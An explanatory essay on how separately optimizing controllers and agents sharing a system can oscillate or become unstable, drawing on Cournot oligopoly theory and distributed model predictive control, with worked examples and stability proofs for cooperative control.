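# Why locally optimizing AI agents can destabilize a shared system

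## What it means for separate optimizers to share a system

A shared system is an industrial plant, network, market or resource whose state depends on the actions of several agents. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes, decides and acts, from a thermostat to a program built on a language model. Each agent usually has a local objective, meaning a goal that counts only what matters to that agent or its owner. A chemical plant may have a controller for each processing unit, and a power network may have one for each area. On the internet, many senders share links, and each adjusts its own sending rate.

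Agents that each perform well on their own objective can still make the shared system wasteful or cause it to oscillate without settling. Control engineers encounter this problem in industrial plants, and economists have long studied a version of it in markets with few sellers. Both fields have exact results on when it occurs.

### Feedback, stability and coupling

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Åström and Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more dynamical systems influence each other. A thermostat and a room form a closed loop. The thermostat reads the room's temperature and turns on the heat, which changes the temperature the thermostat reads next. The loop is stable if the temperature returns to its setting after a small disturbance, such as someone opening a window, and unstable if deviations grow or never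 settle.

Engineers use feedback to stabilize systems, but badly designed feedback can make a stable system unstable. A heating controller that adds too much heat for each degree of error will overshoot, cut back too far and overshoot again. How strongly a controller reacts to a given deviation is called its gain.

If the next room has its own heater and thermostat and the door between the rooms is open, each heater warms both rooms. This effect of one agent's actions on what another agent is trying to control is called coupling. It creates a feedback loop that doesn't exist when the door is shut. The first heater warms the second room, the second thermostat adjusts its own heater, and that adjustment changes the temperature in the first room. The strength of this feedback depends on the coupling and on both thermostats' gains, so two thermostats that work well with the door shut can work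 badly once it is open.

Much of the exact theory concerns a more elaborate agent, the model predictive control (MPC) controller. It uses a mathematical model of the system to plan a sequence of actions over a future horizon, applies only the first action, measures the result and plans again. Each plan minimizes an objective, typically the squared deviations from a target plus the squared control effort, summed over the horizon. Because the objective and the model are both explicit, engineers can work out exactly what happens when either one leaves out the neighbours.

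### Four ways to divide control

When several MPC controllers run one plant, the designer must decide what each controller knows and what it minimizes. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) compare four arrangements in the textbook chapter *Distributed Model Predictive Control*.

In centralized control, one controller chooses all the actions. If two subsystems have local costs V₁ and V₂, it minimizes

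V = ρ₁V₁ + ρ₂V₂, where both weights are positive and ρ₁ + ρ₂ = 1.

This weighted sum is the common objective. Centralized control is the natural benchmark because no other arrangement can do better on that objective. Pannocchia's (2019) encyclopedia entry, also titled *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, gives two reasons why industry often avoids centralized control. A single large optimization may take too long with the available computing power, and organizations find small local controllers easier to coordinate and maintain. Separate owners may also each refuse a controller that someone else runs.

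Decentralized control is the opposite extreme. Each controller pursues its local objective and plans as if the others did not exist. The controllers need no communication, but their models are wrong wherever there is coupling. The designer knows only that each loop would be stable alone. In the equations for the joint system, each controller also disturbs its neighbour through a term equal to the coupling multiplied by that controller's gain. Rawlings and colleagues call the resulting stability "fragile" because it depends sensitively on the size of these terms.

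Noncooperative control removes the modelling error. The controllers exchange plans, so each can predict how the others will affect it, but each still minimizes its own local cost. Controller one treats controller two's plan as a known disturbance to cancel. The controllers can plan and exchange several times before anyone acts, and each round is called an iterate. If the rounds converge, they end at a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which each controller's action is a best response, meaning the best action for that controller given what the others do. The rounds may not converge, and the plant may be unstable even if they do, so engineers have to check both in each case with a matrix test.

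In cooperative control, the controllers still exchange plans, but each one chooses its own actions to minimize a common objective. No controller gives orders to another. In each round, the controllers make separate proposals, and a weighted average of these becomes the starting point for the next round. Pannocchia reports that these rounds always converge for the standard linear problem and, under suitable assumptions, reach the centralized solution. That solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one agent without harming another.

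### One link and N users

A small example separates the ways in which such arrangements can fail. N agents share a network link with a capacity of 12. Each agent chooses a use x and earns

x × (12 − X),

where X is the total use by all agents. The bracket is the value of one unit of use, which falls as the link fills. When X reaches 12 the network fails and nobody earns anything. *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, presents this game with a capacity of 1. A capacity of 12 gives rounder numbers.

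Total earnings are X(12 − X), which peaks at 36 when X is 6. A centralized controller would set X to 6. Decentralized agents would each plan as if alone and take 6, so two or more of them would bring the network down.

Agents that take account of one another do better. If the others together use S, an agent's best response is to use (12 − S)/2, or zero if S is 12 or more. All N agents are at a best response when each uses 12/(N + 1). Two agents then use 4 each and earn 16 each, or 32 in total. Eleven agents use 1 each and earn 11 in total, less than a third of the most the link could yield.

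The waste arises because each agent ignores the losses it imposes on others. An extra unit of use lowers the value of every unit on the link by 1, but the agent adding it counts only the loss on its own units. Suppose two agents agree to use 3 each, which earns them 18 apiece. Either can then move to 4.5 and earn 20.25, while the other's earnings drop to 13.5. Both have this incentive to use more, and it disappears only when each uses 4. At that point usage stops changing and neither agent has miscalculated, but both earn less than under the agreement. With eleven agents, each bears only about an eleventh of the damage it does.

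### When everyone reacts at once

Whether the agents ever reach that resting place is a separate matter. Suppose that they act in rounds, and that in every round each one jumps to its best response to what the others used in the round before. If every agent is above its equilibrium use by the same amount d, each sees the others using (N − 1)d too much and cuts its own use by half of that. All of them cut at once, so the common error in the next round is

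−(N − 1)/2 × d.

Differences between agents are harmless, because they halve every round. The common error is what can grow.

With two agents, the multiplier is −1/2. If both start at 5, they move to 3.5, then 4.25, then 3.875, converging on 4. With three agents, the multiplier is −1, and they cycle forever. If each starts at 4, they all drop to 2, return to 4 and drop again. They earn the full 36 in one round and nothing in the next, for an average of 18. Staying at their equilibrium would earn them 27 every round.

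With four agents, the multiplier is −1.5. The equilibrium is 2.4 each, but if each starts at 2.6, their use goes to 2.1, 2.85, 1.73 and then 3.41, which overloads the link. Three rounds later, they all use nothing. Each then sees an empty link and takes 6, the amount it would want if it were alone. Their total demand is 24, twice the capacity, so they all drop back to zero. From then on, the link alternates between idle and overloaded, and the agents earn nothing.

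| Agents | Equilibrium use, each | Total earned at equilibrium (best possible: 36) | Multiplier of a common error | Fraction w of the way that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 | −0.5 | any, up to a full jump |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | −1 | below 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 23.04 | −1.5 | below 0.8 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | −5 | below 0.33 |

Economists call this the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Theocharis published the pattern of two, three and four sellers in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008), in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that the Swedish economist Palander had already stated it in 1939. Neither Theocharis nor Palander worked out what happens once the swings reach zero output. Cánovas and colleagues proved that with more than four identical firms, every starting point leads to the alternation between zero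 and the single-firm amount, unless total output starts at exactly its equilibrium value.

Firms with different costs follow a similar pattern. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, proved that simultaneous best responses with a linear price end either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two rounds. In the cycle, high use in one round causes low use in the next, which causes high use again.

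The timing of updates matters as much as the number of agents. Liu and colleagues note that agents do reach the equilibrium if they update one at a time, because the game has a potential, which is a single function that rises whenever any one agent improves its own position. Each separate improvement raises this function, so the sequence cannot return to where it began. If the four agents at 2.6 move in turn, the first goes to 2.1, and the others, each seeing the moves already made, go to 2.35, 2.48 and 2.54. Total use is then 9.46, close to the equilibrium value of 9.6. When the agents move together, each responds to levels of use that the others are changing at the same moment.

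### Smaller steps

Agents that cannot take turns can each move only part of the way to their best response. If each covers a fraction w of the distance per round, the common error is multiplied by 1 − w(N + 1)/2 each round, so it shrinks as long as w is below 4/(N + 1). Eleven agents must therefore cover less than a third of the distance per round. At one sixth, they remove the common error in a single round, but the smaller steps also slow the reduction of differences between them, which shrink by only a twelfth per round and take about eight rounds to halve.

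This threshold assumes that all agents are equally cautious. *Cournot Models* (Szidarovszky, Smith and Rassenti, 2009) gives the condition for agents with different step sizes. In the notation used here, the sum of w/(4 − w) over all agents must be less than 1. An agent that jumps all the way (w = 1) adds one third to this sum. If two of eleven agents do so, the other nine must keep their steps below one seventh. If three do, their contributions alone add up to 1, and no amount of caution by the other eight can make the system stable. When the agents have several owners, one owner's caution therefore protects the system only if enough of the other owners are cautious too.

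Other economists soon objected that Theocharis's result depended on his adjustment rule. McManus and Quandt showed in 1961 that the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms if each adjusts continuously towards its best response, as Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*. Fisher (1961), in *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution*, reached the same conclusion, but added that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers". These findings are compatible with Theocharis's because the safe step shrinks as N grows, and continuous adjustment is the limit of very small steps, each taken with fresh knowledge of what the others are doing. Szidarovszky and colleagues also describe how a delay in learning the others' output can destabilize the equilibrium even under continuous adjustment and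 set off lasting cycles. The instability therefore comes from agents making large moves on old information, and a market or network can have many users without it.

The formula can also fail when people make the decisions. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot process*, ran experimental markets with four firms, where best responses should in theory have produced growing swings. They found no such swings, and the markets behaved no differently from one in which inertia should have ensured convergence. The participants evidently did not follow the best-response rule. Software that computes a best response and applies it in full, at the same time as every other copy, would fit the formula's assumptions much more closely.

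### A different objective

Smaller steps bring the agents to their equilibrium but don't improve it. Eleven agents taking small steps settle at 1 unit each and together earn 11 out of a possible 36. To reach 36, they must pursue something other than their individual payoffs.

One way is to charge for use. With three agents, a charge of 4 per unit lowers the best response to (8 − S)/2 and moves the equilibrium from 3 units each to 2, which gives the ideal total of 6. The charge doesn't change how strongly the agents react to each other, so the multiplier is still −1. Agents that start at 3 units each drop to 1, return to 3, and keep cycling around the ideal of 2. If the charge is counted as part of the total, they earn a combined 27 in every round, the same as at the old, poor equilibrium.

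The common objective also moves the resting point to a total of 6 and makes the reactions stronger. An agent that wants to maximize total earnings should use 6 − S, so it offsets all of the others' excess instead of half. If all the agents jump at the same time, the multiplier of a common error is −(N − 1), twice as large as before. Even two agents with this shared goal now overcorrect and fail to settle. From 4 each, both cut to 2 to make room, then see spare capacity and return to 4, and together they earn 32 in every round.

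Averaging fixes this. If each of the two agents goes only halfway, they move from 4 to 3 and stay there, earning 36. In general, with N agents, a step of 1/N removes the common error in one round. Cooperative MPC likewise needs both a common objective and weights that sum to 1.

When the common objective weights the agents equally, every division of the 6 units gives the same total, so the objective does not determine how to divide them. If one agent's weight is even slightly larger, the best plan gives that agent all 6 units. This may be acceptable inside one company, where the same owner collects all the earnings. Separate owners have to compare the plan with what they would earn without it. At a total of 6, each unit earns 6, so an owner whose agent earns 16 at the two-agent equilibrium loses by cooperating if the agent gets less than about 2.67 units, unless someone pays the owner the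 difference.

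## Two controllers that know each other's plans and still fail

The agents on the shared link overreacted because each responded to what the others had done in the previous round. Noncooperative controllers exchange plans before acting, but their plans may never settle, or may settle on ones that make the plant unstable. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl analyse both failures for two controllers in *Distributed Model Predictive Control*. They assume that each controller has an exact model of how both plans will affect its own output, and that the plant would return to its targets if both controllers did nothing.

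### How one controller responds to the other's plan

The plant has two inputs, such as valve positions, and two outputs, such as temperatures. Controller one uses input u₁ to keep output y₁ on target, and controller two does the same with u₂ and y₂. Each input affects both outputs. All quantities are deviations from their desired values, so the targets are zero. A plan is a list of N future values of an input, and in the equations below u₁ and u₂ stand for whole plans.

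Because the model is linear, the future values of y₁ are the sum of three parts:

y₁ = F₁x₁ + S₁₁u₁ + S₁₂u₂.

The term F₁x₁ is the path y₁ would take from the current state x₁ if both inputs stayed at zero. The matrix S₁₁ converts controller one's plan into its effect on y₁, and S₁₂ does the same for controller two's plan. Controller one minimizes its local objective,

V₁ = ½(q₁|y₁|² + r₁|u₁|²),

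where |y₁|² is the sum of the squared deviations over the horizon, |u₁|² is the sum of the squared control efforts, and q₁ and r₁ set their relative importance. (The general version adds a penalty on the final state.) Controller one cannot change u₂, so it takes S₁₂u₂ as given. Setting the derivative of V₁ with respect to u₁ to zero gives

(q₁S₁₁ᵀS₁₁ + r₁I)u₁ = −q₁S₁₁ᵀ(F₁x₁ + S₁₂u₂).

Solving for u₁ gives the best response:

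u₁ = K₁x₁ + L₁u₂.

K₁ determines how controller one reacts to the state of the plant, and L₁ determines how it reacts to the other controller's plan. If each plan contained only one action, L₁ would be the number −q₁s₁₁s₁₂/(q₁s₁₁² + r₁). When the effort penalty r₁ is small relative to q₁s₁₁², this is close to −s₁₂/s₁₁. Controller one then cancels nearly all of the other's effect on y₁, and it has to move further to do so when its own input affects y₁ less than the other's does.

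Controller two's best response has the same form, u₂ = K₂x₂ + L₂u₁.

### One test for the plans and one for the plant

In each iterate, both controllers compute their best responses to each other's latest plans. They then move part of the way, by fractions w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances between the current plans and a pair of plans that are best responses to each other. One iterate changes them to

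new e₁ = (1 − w₁)e₁ + w₁L₁e₂

new e₂ = w₂L₂e₁ + (1 − w₂)e₂.

L is the matrix of coefficients on the right-hand side. Each eigenvalue of L is the factor by which L multiplies a particular pattern of errors in each round. Its magnitude determines whether those errors grow or shrink, and by how much. If the eigenvalue is complex, the errors also oscillate or spiral. The exchange converges from every starting point if all the eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1.

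If the exchange converges, the final plans satisfy both best-response equations:

u₁ − L₁u₂ = K₁x₁ and u₂ − L₂u₁ = K₂x₂.

The fractions w₁ and w₂ have dropped out, so they affect whether and how fast the plans converge but not where they end up. Solving the two equations gives both plans as multiples of the current state. If K is the matrix that gives the first action of each plan, so that the controllers apply u = Kx, the plant moves from one sample to the next according to

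x⁺ = Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x,

where A describes the plant without control and B describes the effect of the inputs. The plant settles if every eigenvalue of A + BK also has a magnitude below 1.

A system can pass the test on L and still fail the test on A + BK. For a single MPC controller, engineers usually prove stability by showing that the optimal cost falls at every step. Two controllers have two costs, and neither cost is guaranteed to fall when both controllers carry out their best responses. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) note in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* that the single-cost proof fails for planners with separate objectives unless their game has a potential, as the game on the shared link does. They add that such planners can destabilize each other even when their local dynamics are stable.

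### An equilibrium that the exchange moves away from

An example from Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl is small enough to check by hand. It ignores the time that the plant takes to respond and asks only which constant inputs will bring both outputs to a target of 1. The outputs are

y₁ = −0.5u₁ + u₂ and y₂ = 2u₁ + u₂,

and effort costs nothing. Controller one reaches its target by choosing u₁ = 2u₂ − 2, and controller two reaches its own by choosing u₂ = 1 − 2u₁. Both equations hold only at u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. At that point both outputs are exactly on target, so even a centralized controller could do no better.

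Suppose the controllers begin with the inputs they would choose if they ignored each other, u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 1, and each then moves halfway to its best response in every round. The inputs go from (−2, 1) to (−1, 3), (1.5, 3) and (2.75, 0.5), spiraling outward around the equilibrium at (0, 1). The eigenvalues of L have magnitude 1.12, so after ten rounds the inputs are about three times as far from the equilibrium as they were at the start.

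If the controllers trade outputs, with the plant and targets unchanged, so that controller one regulates y₂ and controller two regulates y₁, the best responses become u₁ = (1 − u₂)/2 and u₂ = 1 + u₁/2. The equilibrium is still at (0, 1), but the distance from it now shrinks by a factor of 0.56 per round. Each controller's input now affects its assigned output more strongly than the other controller's input does, or at least not much less strongly, so its corrections are smaller.

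By the usual definition, (0, 1) is a Nash equilibrium under either assignment of outputs, because neither controller can gain by moving alone. The textbook's wording can mislead here, because Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl write that the game "does not have a Nash equilibrium" when an eigenvalue of L has magnitude 1 or more. Venkat's 2006 dissertation, also titled *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, is more precise. It describes a similar case in which the equilibrium exists where the two best-response lines cross but is not stable, so the exchange does not return to it after a displacement.

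### When smaller steps help

On the shared link, small enough steps always brought the agents to their equilibrium. In the exchange of plans, this depends on the undamped best-response map, which is the matrix L would be if both controllers moved all the way in every round. Suppose that both use the same fraction w. An eigenvalue μ of the undamped map then becomes

1 − w(1 − μ).

For small w, this has magnitude below 1 exactly when the real part of μ is below 1. Smaller steps can therefore make the exchange converge only if every eigenvalue of the undamped map has real part below 1. The map for N agents on the shared link has eigenvalues −(N − 1)/2 and 1/2, so it meets this condition for any number of agents.

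In the example with targets of 1, the undamped eigenvalues are 2i and −2i. Their real part is zero, so smaller steps make the exchange converge, provided both controllers move less than 0.4 of the way. Those fractions add up to less than 1, which breaks the textbook's rule that they add up to exactly 1. One of the textbook's exercises keeps the rule but uses 0.2 for one controller and 0.8 for the other. The errors then shrink by a factor of about 0.89 per round, whichever controller takes the smaller step. Under the rule, the exchange converges whenever one of the fractions is below about 0.28.

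Changing one sign makes this remedy fail. If y₁ is 0.5u₁ + u₂ instead of −0.5u₁ + u₂, the equilibrium remains at (0, 1), but the undamped eigenvalues become 2 and −2. With equal steps, the eigenvalue of 2 becomes 1 + w, which is above 1 for every positive w. Smaller steps slow the divergence, but no choice of step sizes, equal or unequal, stops it. Taking turns, which worked for the four agents on the link, also fails here because each round of turns multiplies the error by 4.

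Even when smaller steps make the plans converge, they cannot stabilize a plant that is unstable under the converged plans. Those plans don't depend on w₁ or w₂, so changing these fractions does not change A + BK.

### The speed and strength of cross-effects

Real plants take time to respond, and this can determine whether the controllers succeed. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl show this with three versions of a plant, described by transfer functions, which give the response of an output to an input over time. For example, 0.5/(0.225s + 1) means that a lasting increase of 1 in the input eventually raises the output by 0.5, with about 63% of that rise occurring in the first 0.225 time units. Setting s to zero gives the eventual change, and larger coefficients on s generally mean a slower response.

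| | Original plant | Outputs swapped | Slower cross-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of u₁ on y₁ | 1/(s² + 0.4s + 1) | −0.5/((0.5s + 1)(0.25s + 1)) | 1/(s² + 0.4s + 1) |
| Effect of u₂ on y₁ | 0.5/(0.225s + 1) | 1.5/(0.75s² + 1.2s + 1) | 0.5/(0.9s + 1) |
| Effect of u₁ on y₂ | −0.5/((0.5s + 1)(0.25s + 1)) | 1/(s² + 0.4s + 1) | −0.5/((2s + 1)(s + 1)) |
| Effect of u₂ on y₂ | 1.5/(0.75s² + 1.2s + 1) | 0.5/(0.225s + 1) | 1.5/(0.75s² + 1.2s + 1) |
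| Largest eigenvalue of L (magnitude) | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Largest eigenvalue of A + BK (magnitude) | plans do not converge | 1.03 | 0.88 |

The controllers measure the plant every 0.2 time units and plan 30 actions ahead. They give deviations a weight of 1 and effort a weight of only 0.01, so they penalize large moves only lightly. In every round, each controller moves its plan halfway to its best response. With two plans of 30 actions, L is a 60-by-60 matrix.

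In the original plant, the long-run effects look harmless. Increasing u₁ by 1 eventually changes y₁ by 1 and y₂ by −0.5, and increasing u₂ by 1 eventually changes y₂ by 1.5 and y₁ by 0.5. Each controller has more influence over its own output than the other controller has. If the two only had to agree on constant inputs, the same half-step exchange would shrink their errors to 0.54 times their previous size each round.

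The plans for the near future still diverge because the cross-effects are faster than the direct ones. Output y₁ responds to u₂ more than four times faster than to u₁, and y₂ responds to u₁ three times faster than to u₂. Any move controller two plans affects y₁ almost at once, while controller one's own input takes about 1.8 time units to first bring y₁ to its new level, after which y₁ overshoots by about half. Controller one therefore has to plan a large move to cancel the disturbance early. That move quickly disturbs y₂, and controller two has the same difficulty cancelling it.

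Each round increases the disagreement by about 11%, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds. More communication therefore leaves the plans further from the equilibrium. The growth factor of 1.11 is the magnitude of an eigenvalue for half steps. Smaller steps might still make these plans converge, but that depends on the eigenvalue's real part, which can't be determined from its magnitude alone.

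An engineer might respond by swapping the outputs so that each controller works through its fast connection. The largest eigenvalue of L then falls to 0.63, so the plans converge quickly. But each controller's input now affects the other controller's output more than its own. An increase of 1 in u₁ eventually changes controller one's output by −0.5 and controller two's by 1. An increase of 1 in u₂ eventually changes controller two's output by 0.5 and controller one's by 1.5.

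Engineers measure this kind of mismatch with the relative gain array. It compares an input's effect on its own output when the other input stays fixed and when the other controller holds its own output on target. A value near 1 means that the other controller makes little difference. The value is 0.86 for the original pairing and 0.14 for the swapped pairing. With the swapped outputs, an increase of 1 in u₁ eventually lowers y₁ by 0.5 if u₂ stays fixed, but by seven times as much, 3.5, if controller two adjusts u₂ to keep y₂ on target.

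The closed loop is unstable under the swapped pairing, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.03. At every sample, the controllers reach a set of plans that neither can improve alone, but carrying out these plans makes deviations grow by about 3% per sample, doubling in roughly 23 samples. Without any control, the same plant would return to its targets. Both pairings therefore fail, and a system with two inputs and two outputs has no others.

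The plant with slower cross-effects gives the clearest evidence that speed caused the original failure. Both cross-effects are four times slower than in the original plant, and nothing else differs. The controllers have their original outputs again, and the eventual effects, the objectives and the horizon are unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of L drops from 1.11 to 0.61, the largest eigenvalue of A + BK is 0.88, and the plant settles.

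Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl conclude that exchanging plans does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. Noncooperative control is stable if the coupling is weak enough, in both the short and the long run, but so is decentralized control, which requires no communication. They therefore see few advantages in noncooperative control.

### Competition as the cause

Rawlings and Stewart (2007), in *Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers*, had drawn a similar conclusion from simpler cases in which each controller plans a single action. With one set of objectives, the exchange of plans converges to a Nash equilibrium close to the Pareto optimal point that a centralized controller would choose. With another, it converges to an equilibrium far from that point, so controllers that begin with nearly ideal plans can make them worse in every round. In a further case, the equilibrium is close to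 ideal, but the plans move away from it until the inputs reach their physical limits and stay there. Each controller knows exactly how the others' actions will affect it. Rawlings and Stewart write that "none of the undesirable behavior is caused by a lack of knowledge" and attribute the failures to competition between the controllers' objectives.

Venkat's simulations of small process-control examples support this view. In one, a model of a distillation column is unstable under decentralized control and remains unstable when the controllers exchange plans. In another, a mathematical example that is unstable without control, both arrangements stabilize the system, but the control objective, where lower is better, is nearly twice as high as under centralized control. Exchanging plans makes almost no difference, with an excess of 98.2% compared with 98.3% for controllers that ignore each other.

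*Integration of control theory and scheduling methods for supply chain management* (Subramanian, Rawlings and colleagues, 2011) gives a clear example of this competition. Two water tanks each have a controller that must lower the level from 7 to 3. Controller one can drain its tank into the other tank or out of the system, but its objective penalizes the second option 100 times as heavily for the same flow. Controller two has the same choice, and each unit of water it sends back to the first tank arrives with some extra water.

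To remove a given amount of water in one step with the smallest penalty under its own objective, either controller would send about 99% of it through the less penalized valve, which drains into the other's tank. Each controller can foresee the water coming into its tank, but its objective gives no weight to the trouble its own releases cause in the other tank. The system is unstable under this noncooperative control. When both controllers minimize the combined penalty instead, using the same procedure for exchanging plans, the levels settle.

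It is less certain how often such conflicts arise in practice. Rawlings and Stewart report that Venkat found it "rather easy" to produce instability in typical small examples, but they expect very strong interaction to be unusual in large chemical plants, where material mostly flows from one unit to the next and only some of it returns upstream. These failures can happen in tightly coupled systems, but they do not imply that most systems with several controllers are unstable.

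### Why retuning one controller can undo stability

With a suitable final penalty, a single MPC controller with a perfect model is stable for every choice of its performance settings, so an engineer can make it faster or gentler without proving stability again. Noncooperative control lacks this guarantee, and Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl call the need to repeat the analysis its main drawback. The eigenvalues of L and A + BK depend "in a nonobvious way" on both controllers' models, weights and final penalties, and on the horizon length. The eigenvalues of L also depend on the step fractions. An engineer has to check both matrices again after changing any of these settings.

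The example with targets of 1 shows how an apparent improvement can do damage. Suppose that controller one now also counts its effort and minimizes

(y₁ − 1)² + r₁u₁².

Controller one's best response becomes u₁ = 0.5(u₂ − 1)/(0.25 + r₁). Controller two is unchanged, and both still move halfway in each round. The equilibrium stays at (0, 1) for any r₁, because controller one's effort is zero there.

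With r₁ = 0.25, the largest eigenvalue of L is 0.87 and the exchange converges. If controller one's owner lowers r₁ to 0.05 for tighter control, controller one removes five sixths of the error in y₁ caused by a fixed offset in controller two's input, up from half. This is a clear improvement when controller one is tested alone, but in the exchange with controller two, the largest eigenvalue rises to 1.04 and the inputs diverge. The exchange converges only if r₁ is above about 0.083. That limit also depends on controller two's settings, so controller one's owner cannot work it out from controller one's model and objective alone.

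Retuning causes a further difficulty for planners that predict each other instead of exchanging plans. Each planner then needs a model of the other's objective so that it can calculate the equilibrium for itself. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) examines two such agents that control a single quantity x, which changes according to

x⁺ = 0.8x + u₁ + u₂,

with both inputs limited to the range from −50 to 50. If neither agent acts, x shrinks by a fifth at every step. The loop is stable if both agents use one particular model of the game, and it is also stable if both use another. When one agent uses the first model and the other uses the second, x grows, even though both agents forecast at every step that it will shrink. The growth ends far from the target, once the agents' predictions of each other's actions reach the input limits. An owner who retunes one agent without telling the other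 owner could create this kind of mismatch, even if the new settings would be stable with both agents informed.

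## Two reactors and a separator under a common objective

Exchanging plans did not prevent instability when controllers had competing objectives. In *Cooperative distributed model predictive control*, Stewart, Venkat and colleagues (2010) had controllers keep exchanging plans but gave them all the same objective. They proved that this stabilizes a linear plant no matter how strongly its parts interact, and compared it with the other three arrangements on a simulated chemical plant.

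### A plant that recycles most of its flow

The plant turns a raw material A into a product B in two reactors, and some of the B degrades into a by-product C. The contents of reactor one flow into reactor two and then into a separator, which draws off the product and sends most of the remaining material back to reactor one. In normal operation, 75 kg of material enters the separator every second and 66.2 kg returns to reactor one through the recycle stream, while only 8.8 kg of fresh material enters the plant. A change that one unit makes to the flow therefore travels around the loop and affects that unit again.

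Each reactor's controller sets that reactor's fresh feed and heating, and the separator's controller sets the recycle flow and the separator's heating. Each local objective gives the unit's liquid level a weight of 1. The reactor objectives also give temperature a weight of 0.1 and composition almost none, while the separator's objective gives the share of B in the product a weight of 1,000.

In the simulation, the target for this share changes after half a second. Under the local objectives, only the separator's controller has much reason to respond, although the reactors make the B. If the separator's controller changes the recycle flow, the level in reactor one moves. Controller one then corrects the level by changing the fresh feed, regardless of the effect on the product. Under the common objective V, all three controllers are penalized for the product error.

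### The algorithm

The controllers measure the plant every 0.1 seconds and then go through these steps:

1. Each controller takes its plan from the previous sample, deletes the action it has already applied and adds a zero at the end. A zero leaves the input at its steady value. Engineers call the result a warm start.
2. The controllers send each other their current plans.
3. Each controller finds the plan for its own inputs that minimizes V, on the assumption that the others keep to their current plans.
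4. Each controller moves its plan a fraction of the way towards this proposal. The fractions are positive and add up to 1, so three controllers might each move a third of the way.
5. The controllers repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plans barely change or time runs out.
6. Each controller applies the first action of its current plan.

Noncooperative control can use the same procedure with a local cost in place of V in step 3. The earlier example, with outputs y₁ = −0.5u₁ + u₂ and y₂ = 2u₁ + u₂ and targets of 1, shows the difference when the common cost is the sum of the two squared errors. At the starting inputs (−2, 1), the common cost is 17. With u₂ fixed at 1, controller one proposes u₁ = 0, which would lower the cost to zero. With u₁ fixed at −2, controller two proposes u₂ = 2.5, which would lower it to 12.5. Both move halfway, to (−1, 1.75), and the cost falls to 3.1. The next two rounds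 lower it to 1.4 and 0.8. When the controllers took the same half steps towards their local best responses, the common cost went from 17 to 6.3, 26.6 and 28.5.

Averaging slows convergence here, since controller one's proposal would have reached the optimum immediately if controller two had kept its input unchanged. But neither controller needs to know this in advance, and each later round shrinks the errors to at most 0.76 times their previous size. Swapping the outputs between the controllers changes nothing, because each controller's objective already includes both. The version with one sign changed, which no step size could make converge under local objectives, also converges, but its strong coupling makes cooperation slow, with errors shrinking only to 0.93 times their previous size each round.

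### Why the common cost keeps falling

The proof by Stewart and colleagues depends on V being convex, or bowl-shaped. This means that the cost of any plan between two others is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. V is convex because the model is linear and the costs are squares.

Let (u₁, u₂) be the current plans of two controllers, and let u₁* and u₂* be their proposals. Moving by the fractions w₁ and w₂ produces a weighted average of two joint plans, (u₁*, u₂) and (u₁, u₂*). Its cost satisfies

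V(new plans) ≤ w₁V(u₁*, u₂) + w₂V(u₁, u₂*) ≤ V(u₁, u₂).

The left inequality follows from convexity. The right one holds because each controller could have proposed its current plan again, so the proposal it chose cannot have a higher V. In the first round of the example, the three quantities are 3.1, 6.3 and 17. The right inequality can fail under noncooperative control, because a proposal that minimizes V₁ may raise V.

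The argument holds even when optimization is imperfect. A controller that runs out of time can resubmit its current plan, and V will still not rise. If all the controllers do optimize and the rounds continue indefinitely, the plans converge to the centralized optimum, provided that no constraint links one controller's inputs to another's.

So more rounds within one sample never make the joint plan worse. To show that the plant itself settles, Stewart and colleagues use V as a Lyapunov function. Such a function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Under mild further conditions, a system with such a function must approach its target.

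Suppose the controllers have just applied the first actions of plans with total cost V. Part of that cost, ℓ, belonged to the sample that has now passed. The warm start carries on with the same plans, so its cost is V − ℓ. The zero at its end adds nothing, because V already includes a final penalty equal to the cost of leaving the inputs at zero forever after the horizon. Any further rounds can only lower the cost, and therefore

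V(next sample) ≤ V(this sample) − ℓ.

V cannot fall below zero, so the amounts ℓ must shrink towards zero, and the deviations shrink with them.

The argument also needs two constraints on the plans. If part of the plant is unstable by itself, the plans must bring that part to rest by the end of the horizon, because its inputs are zero after that and it would otherwise diverge. Near the target, the controllers must also limit the size of their plans in proportion to the remaining deviation. Otherwise, a leftover plan could push the plant away from a target it had already reached.

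The coupling strength and the number of rounds do not appear in these inequalities. The same proof covers any finite number of controllers. It also covers controllers that must estimate their unit's state from local measurements and all the controllers' inputs because they cannot measure all of it, as long as the estimation errors go to zero.

Stability holds even with no rounds, so it guarantees little on its own. The rounds are there to improve performance. On a plant that is stable without control, zero rounds would mean finishing the old plan and then leaving the inputs alone while the plant drifts back to its target.

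The proof also removes the main drawback of noncooperative control, which is having to recheck stability after every retuning. Engineers can change the weights in V within broad limits and keep the stability guarantee, but they have to give every controller the new objective.

### Costs after the change of target

Stewart and colleagues simulated the same change of product target under each arrangement. The cost covers the whole response, and lower is better.

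| Arrangement | Cost | Excess over centralized control |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 1.76 | none |
| Cooperative, ten iterates | 1.94 | 9.9% |
| Cooperative, one iterate | 3.12 | 77% |
| Noncooperative | 4.69 | 166% |
| Decentralized | 185 | about 10,400% |

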